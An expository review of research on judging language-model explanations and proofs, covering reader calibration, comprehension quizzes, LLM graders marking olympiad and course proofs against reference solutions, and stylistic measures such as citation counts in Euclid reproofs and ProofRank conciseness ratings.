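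To measure how well confidence matched accuracy, the researchers put answers with similar confidence into groups and calculated:

> calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

If someone gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right and six are right, the calibration error for that group is 30 percentage points. The calibration gap is the difference between the model's calibration error and that of people reading its answers. For all three models, readers' confidence matched accuracy less well than the model's own confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers trusted the answers too much.

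The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people scored about 0.6. So the models' confidence contained information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

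A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones between 24 and 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", in about nine words. People had more confidence in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confidence when there was no reasoning at all. But the long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version.

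The readers mostly lacked specialist knowledge, which limits how far this result applies. When they overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Someone who can check a calculation may learn more from seeing it in full. The researchers also chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only about half to two-thirds of the time. Expecting an ordinary mix of questions may explain some of the readers' overconfidence.

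Steyvers and colleagues then simulated matching the wording to the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" when confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was higher. To do this, they kept only the existing responses in which wording and confidence already matched. Both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not help people find a better one.

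These models are now old, and more recent papers address the length effect only indirectly. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations tended to get higher ratings from people (a correlation of 0.458) and from language models (0.506), but they may simply have been better. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. So style may matter less than length, or the effect may depend on the task.

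### Ratings compared with quiz scores

Researchers can check readers' ratings of a text by asking them questions about it. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) did this with 150 crowdworkers and summaries of 50 biomedical papers. Each paper had one summary written by a person and six by GPT-4, which was told in most cases to favor a quality such as simplicity or coherence. Readers rated the human and GPT-4 summaries about equally, but answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human ones. Readability formulas had scored the GPT-4 summaries as easier to read. Readers gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the summaries that GPT-4 had been told to make simple.

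The quiz measured coverage as well as clarity. Its questions were about each study's motivation, methods and results, so a summary that left out the methods could lower its readers' scores even if every sentence was easy to follow. Readers also had to write down what they remembered, and the small differences on that task were not statistically significant.

In a stricter sample that excluded careless responses, Guo and colleagues found that higher ratings on all five qualities went with better quiz scores. The effect was small. A rating one standard deviation higher went with an increase of roughly four or five percentage points in accuracy. Ratings of whether the summary added useful background were among the best predictors.

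In a more discouraging result, Chan and colleagues found almost no correlation between 50 individual readers' ratings of medical summaries and their quiz scores (at most 0.08 in either direction). Each person read three summaries written by experts, then three that GPT-5.2 had personalized after the reader put questions to a chatbot. Average quiz scores rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the personalized ones, and ratings rose on all nine qualities. Because the expert summaries always came first, practice may have contributed to the improvement. The conversation with the chatbot may have contributed too.

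These findings conflict less than they seem to. With only 50 readers, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true one of almost 0.3. Some people give high marks to everything. Guo and colleagues' analysis allowed for such differences between readers, but a simple correlation across readers doesn't. Asking the same person to compare two texts is probably safer than comparing one person's 4 with another's 5.

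### When a good explanation doesn't help

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether highly rated explanations improve decisions. The study had no human participants; the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also, standing in for non-expert readers, made the decisions. In an earlier study, explanations of this kind had received automatic quality scores of 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5.

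The explanations were about a program that predicted one household's weekly electricity use. The judges saw the program's input data and figures for how much each input had affected the prediction. In some trials they also saw an explanation in prose. Over five experiments and 2,730 judgments, they were right this often:

| Task | Without prose | With prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the prediction was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
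| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict the effect of changing an input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a prediction made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the first four differences was statistically significant, but three favored the prose, and the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a modest benefit. The prose also added little because it mostly restated figures the judges already had, whereas an explanation of a proof can supply a reason that the reader lacks.

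The fall from 30% to 15% is the strongest result. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote fluent accounts of predictions based on corrupted data, the judges missed more of the bad predictions. With sound data, the prose raised the share of predictions the judges correctly called reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%. So the prose seems to have made the judges more likely to call any prediction reliable, which is harmful when the prediction is bad.

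The evidence that explanations inflated confidence is weaker. In the second experiment, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without prose, 3.95 with the right explanation and 3.90 with one written for a different week. The rise with the wrong explanation just missed statistical significance. In the first experiment, adding prose to the full set of figures did not significantly change confidence. Lukassen and colleagues say that tests with people are still needed.

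### What only readers can report

One objection to relying on tests is that only readers can say whether a text met their needs. A quiz measures what its author thinks is important. When Chan and colleagues had three medical annotators choose quiz questions for a shared set of papers, their choices overlapped by only 41%. A patient who wanted to know about a treatment might do badly on questions about why the study took place, even if the text told them what they wanted to know. The volunteer in Collins and colleagues' study who wanted a hint could have understood the full solution perfectly, and researchers would have had to ask to find out that it was the wrong kind of help.

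Readers can't report a gap or error that they haven't noticed. A student might honestly give version D of the integral domain proof full marks for clarity. It would be better to ask the student where the proof uses the fact that the system is finite, or why the argument doesn't apply to the integers. A student who followed version B could answer, and one who looked for the answer in version D might find its error. Researchers can also plant errors for readers to find, or limit how long readers have to check a solution, as some experiments on training models have done.

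Complaints are probably more reliable than praise. If a reader gets lost at a particular line, the text failed to make something clear to them, either there or earlier. A reader who reports no trouble may have understood everything, or may not have noticed a missing step.

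## Grading a solution against an expert reference

An expert's reference solution gives a grader a list of things to look for, including steps that a reader might not notice were missing. This works well for judging correctness, but the reference gives little information about who the candidate solution is for or how much detail they need.

### From reference to mark

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses an automatic grader based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark proofs against a reference solution and grading guidelines, but its main results still rely on human experts.

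Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe a longer procedure. They run MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, and they graded model-written proofs for the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad:

1. A language model turned reference solutions into a rubric worth seven points. At least four points had to go to the main ideas and at most three to routine work. The rubric also listed arguments that earn nothing and mistakes that cost points.
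2. The researchers corrected the rubrics by hand, and most needed a lot of correction.
3. A judge model read the problem, the rubric and the candidate proof, and looked for each item or its equivalent.
4. The judge added up the points, took off any deductions, and returned a mark from 0 to 7 with a list of errors.
5. Three judge models did this separately. If their marks were close, the lowest one counted. If not, each judge read all three assessments and marked again.
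6. People reviewed every solution.

The reference gives the grader the final answer if there is one, an approach that works, and a list of steps that any proof using that approach must include. For example, a rubric based on version A, the one-line proof that every finite integral domain is a field, might give three points for showing that multiplication by a is injective, three for using finiteness to show that it is surjective, and one for concluding that some x gives ax = 1.

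A grader can't learn from Version A whether the reader knows the word "injective", or whether "hence surjective" is enough explanation. The MathArena researchers warned the model writing the rubric that an official solution may "skim too quickly over particular steps", and told it to work out what those steps involve. They did this to decide how many points each step deserved, and they told the judge not to comment on the clarity of the explanation.

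A reference also makes proofs that resemble it easier to mark. A former team reserve, commenting on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a post about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, wrote that grading is quick when a clean answer matches the expected proof. A grader may therefore find a proof easy to follow because it resembles the reference, which doesn't help a student who has never seen that reference.

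### When the reference changes the mark

Seeing a reference solution does not reliably make a judge model's yes-or-no verdicts more accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues had eight models judge the same proofs from the Open Proof Corpus with and without the official solution. With the solution, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.7, while o3's rose by 2.8. The largest gain was 4.7 points, for a small model that started at 70.7%. None of the gains was statistically significant.

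For partial credit, however, the judges that Ospanov and colleagues tested agreed with experts much better once they had the reference and marking scheme. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because a judge can check a finished proof line by line, but assessing how far an unfinished one has got requires knowing where its approach leads, not just how to solve the problem some other way.

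Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to mark proofs from 0 to 7 without a reference. On a set of olympiad solutions from MathArena, its mark was within one point of the human mark 31.7% of the time. Always guessing the most common mark would have scored 56%. On 90 solutions to harder olympiad problems, the model did better, scoring 50% compared with 31% for guessing. On both sets, its main fault was marking weak and partly correct proofs too generously.

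*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports that automatic grading failed on proofs from the 2025 USA olympiad, even when the judge model had a reference solution and a marking scheme. A year later, the MathArena judges' combined marks were within one percentage point of the final human marks for each of three models' proofs. That comparison probably overstates the judges' accuracy, because the human reviewers could read the judges' explanations and, on two geometry problems, assumed that the judges had together found every relevant fault.

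### Yes-or-no labels in the Open Proof Corpus

The human judges who labelled the Open Proof Corpus saw the problem, an anonymized proof and, when one was available, the official solution. They wrote a short justification for each verdict and could comment on individual sentences. After the first several hundred proofs, they also saw a list of possible issues in the proof generated by o4-mini, but no verdict from it.

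Dekoninck and colleagues used the 90.4% agreement between judges, which they measured on about a tenth of the proofs, to estimate how often one judge is wrong. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

> 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p of about 5%. The true figure may be higher, because judges may well miss the same subtle errors. Most disagreements arose because a judge overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them.

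A correct proof gets the same label whether it is clear or barely readable. The written justifications preserve more information, but the judges wrote them to support a verdict on correctness. Judges could also decline to grade a proof they found too complex or convoluted. This was sensible, since guesses would have made the labels less reliable, but it means the least readable proofs are the most likely to be missing from the labeled data.

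Judging proofs separately loses information even about correctness. The researchers had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then choose the best. The share of correct choices rose from 26% to 36% when it judged each proof separately, and to 47% when it compared them in pairs. Marks from 0 to 7 had much the same disadvantage as yes-or-no verdicts, so comparing proofs seems to have helped more than a finer scale would.

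Such a corpus also gives limited evidence about explanation because the researchers told the models to write full solutions. Some of them later wrote a prompt for two university contests on MathArena, in which they told models to explain each step carefully and not to skip computation steps. A model that omits little under such instructions may still omit a lot when a student simply asks for a solution.

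### A proof course with two marks

Some graders do mark the writing. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied an undergraduate computer science course at a private US university. Every long proof in the course gets one mark for solution quality and another for writing quality. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an LLM pipeline each graded the same 30 students' answers to a hard five-part question. In the pipeline, two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini chose rubric levels and a third picked the better choice.

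A sample rubric from the course gives up to eight points for solution quality and up to two for writing quality. Full marks for solution quality require a correct outline, with each step carried out "with an appropriate level of detail" and a clearly explained logical flow. An answer with all the main ideas but some flawed or incomplete justifications gets 6.5. The top level for writing quality is for a solution whose logic is easy to follow, even if the outline is implicit, and the lower levels depend on how much effort the solution takes to understand.

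Both marks depend on detail and clear logic, so a solution can lose points twice for one skipped step. The writing rubric doesn't specify whose effort counts, so in practice graders measure their own.

The graders chose the same rubric level this often, over all five parts:

| Pair of graders | Solution quality | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate assistants | 86.67% | 95.33% |
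| Graduate assistant and LLM | 67.33% | 82.00% |
| Undergraduate assistant and LLM | 62.67% | 78.67% |

It would be easy to conclude that people agree about clarity even more than about correctness. But these are raw percentages, and two graders who give nearly everyone full marks will agree nearly always. One correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

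If each assistant gave the top writing mark to 95% of answers, and all lower marks are counted as one level, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). An observed agreement of 95.33% would then give a κ of only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 95% is an assumption, but the example shows that high raw agreement can be weak evidence of consistent grading.

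When the two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. The LLM's disagreements with them often came instead from punishing a real mistake more harshly. It also gave lower marks to students who skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip. It sometimes marked down an answer for taking a different approach from the instructor's, although the prompt included an instruction in capital letters that the two did not have to match.

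The gap grew in the later parts, which depended on earlier ones. On the last part, the assistants agreed with each other about solution quality 93.33% of the time, but each agreed with the LLM 33.33% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues think that the assistants allowed for a student's intentions and earlier mistakes, while the LLM applied the rubric rigidly.

o3-mini was severe about skipped steps, while Gemini was generous to weak proofs. The models and tasks differ, but a single judge can have both faults, giving too much credit for an argument that doesn't work and still demanding that a student write out a step everyone in the class knows. The assistants were applying the conventions of their own course, so they didn't see the missing step as a gap, though a student who had missed the relevant lecture might agree with o3-mini's grading.

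In an earlier trial on four problems, adding the instructor's solution to the prompt had little clear effect. The LLM's agreement with human graders rose from 35% to 40% on solution quality and fell from 65% to 60% on writing quality, but each figure is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. If the drop on writing is real, the LLM may have taken the instructor's level of detail as the standard.

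Thirteen other assistants compared written feedback from the LLM and from people. They often found the LLM's comments useful when an answer had major errors, but too long when the answer was right. One disagreed with an LLM comment that the answer needed more explanation, because the steps were already "pretty clear".

### Giving credit for another route

A second short proof that every finite integral domain is a field shows what goes wrong when a grader follows the reference too closely. Take a nonzero a and list its powers a, a², a³, .... The domain is finite, so two of these powers are equal, say aᵐ = aⁿ with m larger than n. Then aⁿ(aᵐ⁻ⁿ − 1) = 0. Since aⁿ isn't zero, aᵐ⁻ⁿ = 1, so aᵐ⁻ⁿ⁻¹ is the inverse of a. On a five-hour clock, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3, 1 and then 2 again, so the inverse of 2 is 2³, which is 3.

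The powers proof never mentions a map, so a judge who applied the rubric from version A literally would give it no points. The MathArena judges had instructions to match steps by their logical role instead. Both proofs use the absence of zero divisors once, to cancel, and finiteness once, either to force a repeated power or to show that the map reaches every element. A judge who matches those roles would give the powers proof all seven points.

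The matching still depends on the rubric's wording. Dekoninck and colleagues found that some of the model-written rubrics for the 2026 olympiad excluded even minor variations on valid approaches. Small phrasing problems often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with human marks. The researchers had also forbidden the model writing the rubrics to add approaches missing from the official solutions, presumably because it might invent one that doesn't work.

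Mahdavi and colleagues reduce the problem by collecting many reference solutions from an online forum. A model sorts these into groups by similarity and finds the group closest to the solution being graded. It then divides a reference solution from that group into main ideas and smaller steps, and distributes seven points among them. Finally, it grades the solution, checking for direct errors and for contradictions with the reference. The researchers also tried versions that give more points for ideas that are hard to think of, or that give points for reaching the same intermediate results as the reference.

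They validated the method on the 90 harder solutions, which people had graded on a four-level scale, and on the MathArena set. The multi-step methods agreed with the human grades better than the single reading did. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, later used the protocol to grade 1,440 attempts from each of several small models, with a separate rubric for each group of reference solutions. They graded only the finished write-up of each attempt.

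Grouping proofs by approach makes the marks fairer, but it doesn't make them sensitive to clarity. Petrov and colleagues wrote a prompt for sorting proofs of one problem by method. Two proofs belong together if they have the same overall structure and finish for the same essential reason, even if the routine algebra differs. Under that rule, versions A, B and C belong in one group. Version D is incorrect, but it belongs there too because the prompt sorts incorrect proofs by the method they attempt. The same rubric would then apply to all four, and it would not distinguish between A, B and C.

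Alternative answers matter more in legal exams, where two opposite conclusions can both be defensible. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade written legal answers, describes two rules from German law. An examiner must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, but may give it fewer points if the argument is weak. The examiner also must not count an error twice by penalizing later reasoning that is wrong only because of an earlier decision.

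Human graders need grading rules as much as machines do. In one German experiment, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 practice exams using a model solution but no points scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average, though grading sheets narrow such gaps.

Nagl compares eight ways of grading and concludes that the evidence counts against using an LLM judge that has only a reference answer when a student takes a defensible alternative approach. A judge with a rubric written for the task might do better, but Nagl found no study that had tested one on alternative solutions or on errors that follow from an earlier mistake. Nagl proposes giving points for arguments, including separate solution paths in the rubric, and sending unforeseen paths to the examiner.

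Deciding how much to explain is more like answering these legal questions than checking whether a theorem is true. Versions A and B are both defensible, for different readers, so a grader who treats either as the only right answer will mark down good explanations of the other kind.

### Rewriting a proof in another style

One way to test whether a judge responds to style is to change only the style of a proof. In a prompt written for this purpose, MathArena tells a model that the researchers want to test how biased their graders are against certain styles. It then asks the model to rewrite a proof formally and as concisely as possible, keeping "the mathematical content exactly the same". The model must remove restatements of the problem and repeated ideas, but keep every claim, justification, calculation and error.

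Despite that wording, Dekoninck and colleagues report using the prompt for a different purpose. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rewrite each 2026 olympiad proof in the standard style before the judges saw it, and checked by hand that it followed the instructions. They compare the marks from each judge, the combined marks and the final human marks, but not the marks for the original and rewritten proofs, so their results don't show how much, if at all, style affected the grades.

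Rewriting every proof the same way before judging it is reasonable when only correctness matters, but it removes some of the evidence about clarity. A rewriter following these instructions would cut the repeated goals from version C and bring it closer to version B, so a judge would never see the repetition. The rewriter could not fix version A, because it may not add reasons that the original lacks.

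The human graders noticed differences in clarity among the models' proofs that their marks could not record. They consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs easiest to follow. Qwen3.5-397B's proofs were often too short and left out important details, while GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were hard to parse. These are impressions from one contest with six problems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

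### A separate mark for clarity

A clarity item added to an existing rubric tends to have little effect on a single total score. Gonzalez and colleagues give 0.9 out of 1 to proofs with faults of exposition and 0.25 to proofs with fundamental failures of logic, so a proof that only a specialist could follow might lose just a tenth of its mark. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on German law, a judge scores exam-style answers on ten dimensions, including organization and terminology. But the seven dimensions tied to the steps of legal reasoning carry 90 of the 100 points, and ranking the models on those seven alone gives the same order as the full score. The *BenGER* rubric for short answers has four dimensions, one of which is clarity.

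To grade the integral domain proofs for clarity, a grader would first have to specify the reader, such as a student who has worked with rings but hasn't met integral domains or fields. Current models can't be relied on to choose a suitable reader on their own. When the MathArena team asked four AI agents to write blog posts for its site, OpenAI's Sol and Astra produced strong technical work that was too long and specialized for a general audience.

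The grader next needs a list of facts that don't need explaining to the reader. For this student, the list could include the rules of arithmetic in a ring, the idea of a function, and how to count the elements of a finite set. MathArena's instructions for university contests include a rough version. Models could use a theorem if it was famous enough to have something like a Wikipedia page, but not if it came from research papers beyond an early undergraduate course. The rule is about what a model may leave unproved, so it can't replace a list of what the reader knows. Even a term this student may not know, such as "integral domain", has a Wikipedia page.

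To find gaps, the grader checks that each statement in the proof is justified by an earlier line or a fact on the list. A statement without such a justification is a gap, and so is an undefined term. An undefined term that the proof uses six times should count as one gap, for the same reason that a German examiner may not penalize a follow-on error again.

To find redundancy, the grader imagines deleting each statement in turn. A statement is redundant if, without it, the reader would still know the goal and have a reason for everything that follows. This test depends on who the reader is as much as the other one does. An algebraist, for example, already knows both definitions and all the reasons in version B.

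By this method, the four versions come out as follows:

| Version | Gaps for the student | Redundant items for the student | Gaps for the algebraist | Redundant items for the algebraist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| D | no mark | no mark | no mark | no mark |

Version A has five gaps because it omits two definitions and three reasons that version B supplies. For the algebraist, those five items are redundant in B. Version C has ten extra items, made up of eight ring axioms, all of which this student knows, and two repetitions of the goal. Version D gets no clarity mark because it is invalid. The grader has to check correctness first, because a grader looking for gaps would probably stop at D's bad step but might think the reason was missing rather than wrong.

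To turn the counts into a score, we have to decide how much worse a gap is than a redundant item. Suppose each proof starts with ten points and loses two for each gap and half a point for each redundant item. For the student, A scores 0, B scores 10 and C scores 5. For the algebraist, A scores 10, B scores 7.5 and C scores 2.5.

Version B comes first for the student and version A for the algebraist, whatever the weights, but the student's ranking of A and C depends on the invented weights. Version C beats version A only if five gaps outweigh ten redundant items, so a gap must count for more than twice as much as a redundant item. None of these grading studies measures that ratio. Gaps also differ in size, but counting gaps gives a missing definition of "field" the same weight as a missing half-sentence about why 1 appears.

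Mahinpei and colleagues recommend that courses write down their conventions about skipped steps where teaching assistants can edit them. This may not be enough, since o3-mini sometimes marked down unfamiliar approaches despite an explicit instruction not to. The expert who writes the conventions may also misjudge what students know, just as an expert writing a terse reference solution may.

Researchers could at least check that a judge uses the rubric. It should give versions B and C the same mark for correctness but different marks for clarity, and it should change its preference between versions A and B when the named reader changes from the student to the algebraist.

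## Measuring length and detail in correct proofs

Counting gaps and redundant items by hand takes too long for hundreds of proofs. Researchers have therefore looked for features that a computer can measure in correct proofs, such as the number of words, the earlier results cited, or how much text an editor could cut. These measurements show that models write differently from people and from each other. It is harder to tell whether the differences help readers, because the researchers didn't give the proofs to anyone trying to learn from them.

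### Euclid's propositions, proved again

Euclid's *Elements* is a textbook of geometry and number theory from about 300 BC. The proof of each of its 465 propositions may use only 5 postulates, 5 common notions (for example, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other), 132 definitions, and any earlier propositions. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models prove all 465 propositions. The human baseline was Heath's English translation, in an edition that lists what each proof cites.

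Claude Opus 4.6 went through all the propositions three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. A separate copy of the model worked on each proposition. It received the statement and a list of everything it could cite, but not Heath's proof, and it had to write a step-by-step proof and list every item it used. (The models have very likely seen the *Elements* in training, so they may have remembered parts of it.)

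An AI judge checked the proofs for errors. Two of the researchers reviewed every error it reported in Opus's 1,395 proofs and confirmed 26, and Opus redid those proofs until no errors remained. The judge reported no errors in the other two models' proofs. A few errors may have survived, because the judge was told to presume a proof valid unless it could document a specific fault, and the researchers rechecked only 18 of the proofs it had passed.

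To compare two proofs of the same proposition, Li and colleagues calculated the Jaccard similarity of their citations:

> similarity = (number of items both proofs cite) / (number of items at least one of them cites)

If one proof cites four items and another cites the same four plus four more, the similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. Two Opus runs had an average similarity of about 0.68, compared with 0.37 for Opus and Heath. Proofs by different models also tended to overlap more with each other than with Heath's.

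Part of the difference is simply quantity. Heath's proofs cite 4.1 items on average and Opus's cite 7.7, so even if Opus always cited everything that Heath did, the similarity would be only about 0.53. The models also cite different kinds of items:

| Proofs | Average words | Citations per proof | Share of citations to definitions, common notions and postulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath | 314 | 4.1 | 13% |
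| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | over 10 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | 7.7 | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | over 10 | 40% |

Length is a weak guide to detail. GPT-6 Astra's proofs are only 19% longer than Heath's but cite more than two and a half times as many items. Of the three models, it is the closest to Heath in word count, but it took a different route from his more often than the other two did.

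### Spelling out or starting over

Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up" and interpret it as a tendency to argue from foundations instead of citing established results. The counts don't support the impression, given by the percentages, that the models gave up propositions in favour of definitions. Opus cites about 4.6 earlier propositions per proof, compared with about 3.5 for Heath. It also cites about three definitions, common notions or postulates per proof, while Heath cites about one for every two proofs.

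In 68% of Opus's proofs, the judge found the same argument as Heath's at a different level of detail. For example, the model might name a common notion that Heath leaves implicit. Many of the extra citations therefore probably just spell out steps in the same argument. Some may also be due to the instructions, which required the models to list everything they used. When a proof says that two radii are equal, a reference to the definition of a circle may help a beginner, but an experienced geometer doesn't need it. The expertise reversal effect suggests that it could even hinder the experienced reader.

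The complaint about ignoring established results is stronger for the 27% of proofs in which Opus took a different route. In these proofs, on average, 47% of the items that Opus cited and Heath didn't were ones that Heath's citations depend on, directly or through other results. In such cases Opus seems to have redone work already done in a later proposition. But so much of the *Elements* depends on a few foundational items that earlier items picked at random might often be ones Heath's citations depend on too.

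Starting over isn't always worse for the reader. Proposition 5.18 says that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Heath's proof supposes that this is false and derives a contradiction, using propositions 5.17, 5.14 and 5.11. The AI proof cites none of these and returns to Euclid's definition of equal ratios. By that definition, a is to b as c is to d if, for all positive whole numbers m and n, ma compares with nb (greater, equal or less) in the same way as mc compares with nd. In modern notation, a direct proof takes a few lines:

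> We compare m(a + b) with nb. If m is at least n, then m(a + b) is greater than nb, and m(c + d) is greater than nd for the same reason. If m is less than n, subtracting mb from both sides leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b. By assumption, this comes out the same way as comparing mc with (n − m)d. Adding md to both sides of the second comparison gives m(c + d) compared with nd.

A reader who knows the definition but has forgotten the three propositions would probably prefer this version. But if every later proof did the same, the reader would have to work through similar cases repeatedly, and mathematicians establish results partly to spare readers that work.

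Li and colleagues tried to get GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions in its citations. Telling it to do so had almost no effect (d = 0.047). Putting the statements of earlier propositions in a separate table had a small effect (d of about 0.2), but definitions, common notions and postulates still made up at least 42% of its citations.

Li and colleagues also expect the AI proofs to be harder to read because they cite items further back, an average of 111 places in Opus's proofs and 86 in Heath's. This is plausible for an obscure proposition from several books earlier, but less so for a common notion, since any reader of the later books knows it well even though it comes at the very start. The researchers didn't test any readers, so their results can't settle whether the extra citations help.

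### Other sources of extra length

A model's proof can be longer because it explains more or because the model missed a shorter argument. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) has examples of both. On one problem, the human and AI proofs are essentially the same. The human proof looks neater, but the AI proof gives more details, "which makes the inferences easier to understand". On another, the AI system overlooked a shortcut that the human proof uses.

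Similar differences appear in formal proofs, which a computer checks line by line. *Lean Census* (2026) compares libraries of proofs in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. The median proof is 22 to 49 tokens long in the AI-generated libraries and 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. AI-generated proofs also state 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate facts per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in human-written proofs. These facts might help a person reading the proof, since each one shows what the proof has established so far.

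Formal proofs also provide evidence about reuse. Proving a lemma once and citing it several times makes a proof shorter than repeating the argument at every use. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared proofs with expanded versions that repeat each lemma's proof wherever it is used. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the compression available to them, while those in mathlib, a large human-written library, achieved 73%. Among proofs that call no automation, the gap was narrower, with 55% for AI-written proofs and 86% for mathlib. This fits the more critical reading of the Euclid results, that models make less use of what is already established.

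Total length also doesn't show where the detail goes. Terence Tao writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that AI-generated proofs often dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over the most novel parts. A proof that explains the hard step at length could have the same number of words as one that spells out routine algebra instead.

### Comparing proofs when both are correct

Petrov and colleagues try to separate necessary length from padding in ProofRank, a benchmark that they released in May 2026 and later expanded. It has 382 high-school contest problems with final answers, but the models must write full proofs. The main results cover 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones.) ProofRank has five measures:

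- Conciseness is how little of the text a model can remove without changing the argument.
- Computational ease is how little the proof relies on long calculations, casework and heavy notation.
- Cognitive simplicity is how easy the ideas are to follow.
- Diversity is how evenly four attempts at the same problem spread over different methods.
- Adaptivity is how often the model can write a correct proof by a method that the prompt names.

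A proof counts only if it passes two checks by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The final answer must match the known one, and every step must follow from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. The second check looks for missing explanation and doesn't verify the whole argument.

The researchers compared the filter with GPT-5.4's verdicts on 200 proofs and settled the disagreements by hand. They concluded that the filter was right 93.5% of the time. In 10 of its 13 mistakes, it passed a proof that was missing an important step, so some proofs with serious gaps still get rated.

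Without the filter, incorrect proofs could raise a model's ratings. A model that can't solve a hard problem may write a smooth, high-level argument that is short and easy to follow because it skips the difficult part. When Petrov and colleagues included incorrect proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol's conciseness rating fell by 375 points because its correct proofs were now compared with simpler wrong ones. The conciseness rating of Step 3.5 Flash, which solves only 34% of the problems, rose by 303. For the five most accurate models, 18 of 20 ratings fell, while for the other eight, 26 of 32 rose.

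Filtering only for a correct final answer removed part of this distortion. But Gemini 3 Flash gained more with this filter than with none, apparently because many of its proofs reached the right answer without justifying it.

### From comparisons to ratings

Some problems need longer proofs than others, so ProofRank compares two models on a problem only if both solved it. A Bradley–Terry model then turns these comparisons into ratings. It gives each model a strength β and assumes that model a beats model b with probability

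> P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_a − β_b + γ))

The γ allows for the tendency of LLM judges to favour whichever proof they see first. The published rating is 400β + 1200.

On cognitive simplicity, the best and worst of the 13 models differ by only 242 points. Dividing by 400 gives a difference in β of 0.605. With γ set to zero, the judge would prefer the higher-rated model's proof with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.605), or about 65%. (Chess ratings use powers of 10 instead of e, so the same gap in chess would mean about 80%.) On conciseness, the gap is about 1,800 points, and the more concise model wins about 99% of comparisons.

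Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.89 with adaptivity, as expected, because an adaptive proof must be correct. Its correlations with the other four measures were between 0.2 and 0.4, so a benchmark that scores only correctness would miss much of the difference in style. With only 13 models, though, these figures are imprecise, and a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The three most accurate models also took the top rating on four of the five measures, so accuracy and style don't seem to conflict.

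### How much of a proof can go

To measure conciseness, Petrov and colleagues have GPT-OSS-120B shorten each proof as far as it can while keeping the argument logically equivalent. If |p| is the number of English words in the original proof p, the compressibility ratio is

> C(p) = |p| / |shortened p|

A 300-word proof that shrinks to 100 words has a ratio of 3. If two ratios are within 10% of each other, the comparison is a tie.

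Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs had an average ratio of 3.5, meaning that on average they were 3.5 times as long as necessary in the shortener's judgment. Google's newer Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 2.9. Both models often restated the goal, defined steps in great detail and repeated the result at the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest average, at 1.43.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the 3.5 figure. When the researchers used a different model to shorten the proofs, it cut more text but left the ranking almost unchanged. The prompt had also told the models to explain each step carefully and not to skip computations, and warned that they would lose marks otherwise, so some of the removed text may have been there because the prompt asked for it.

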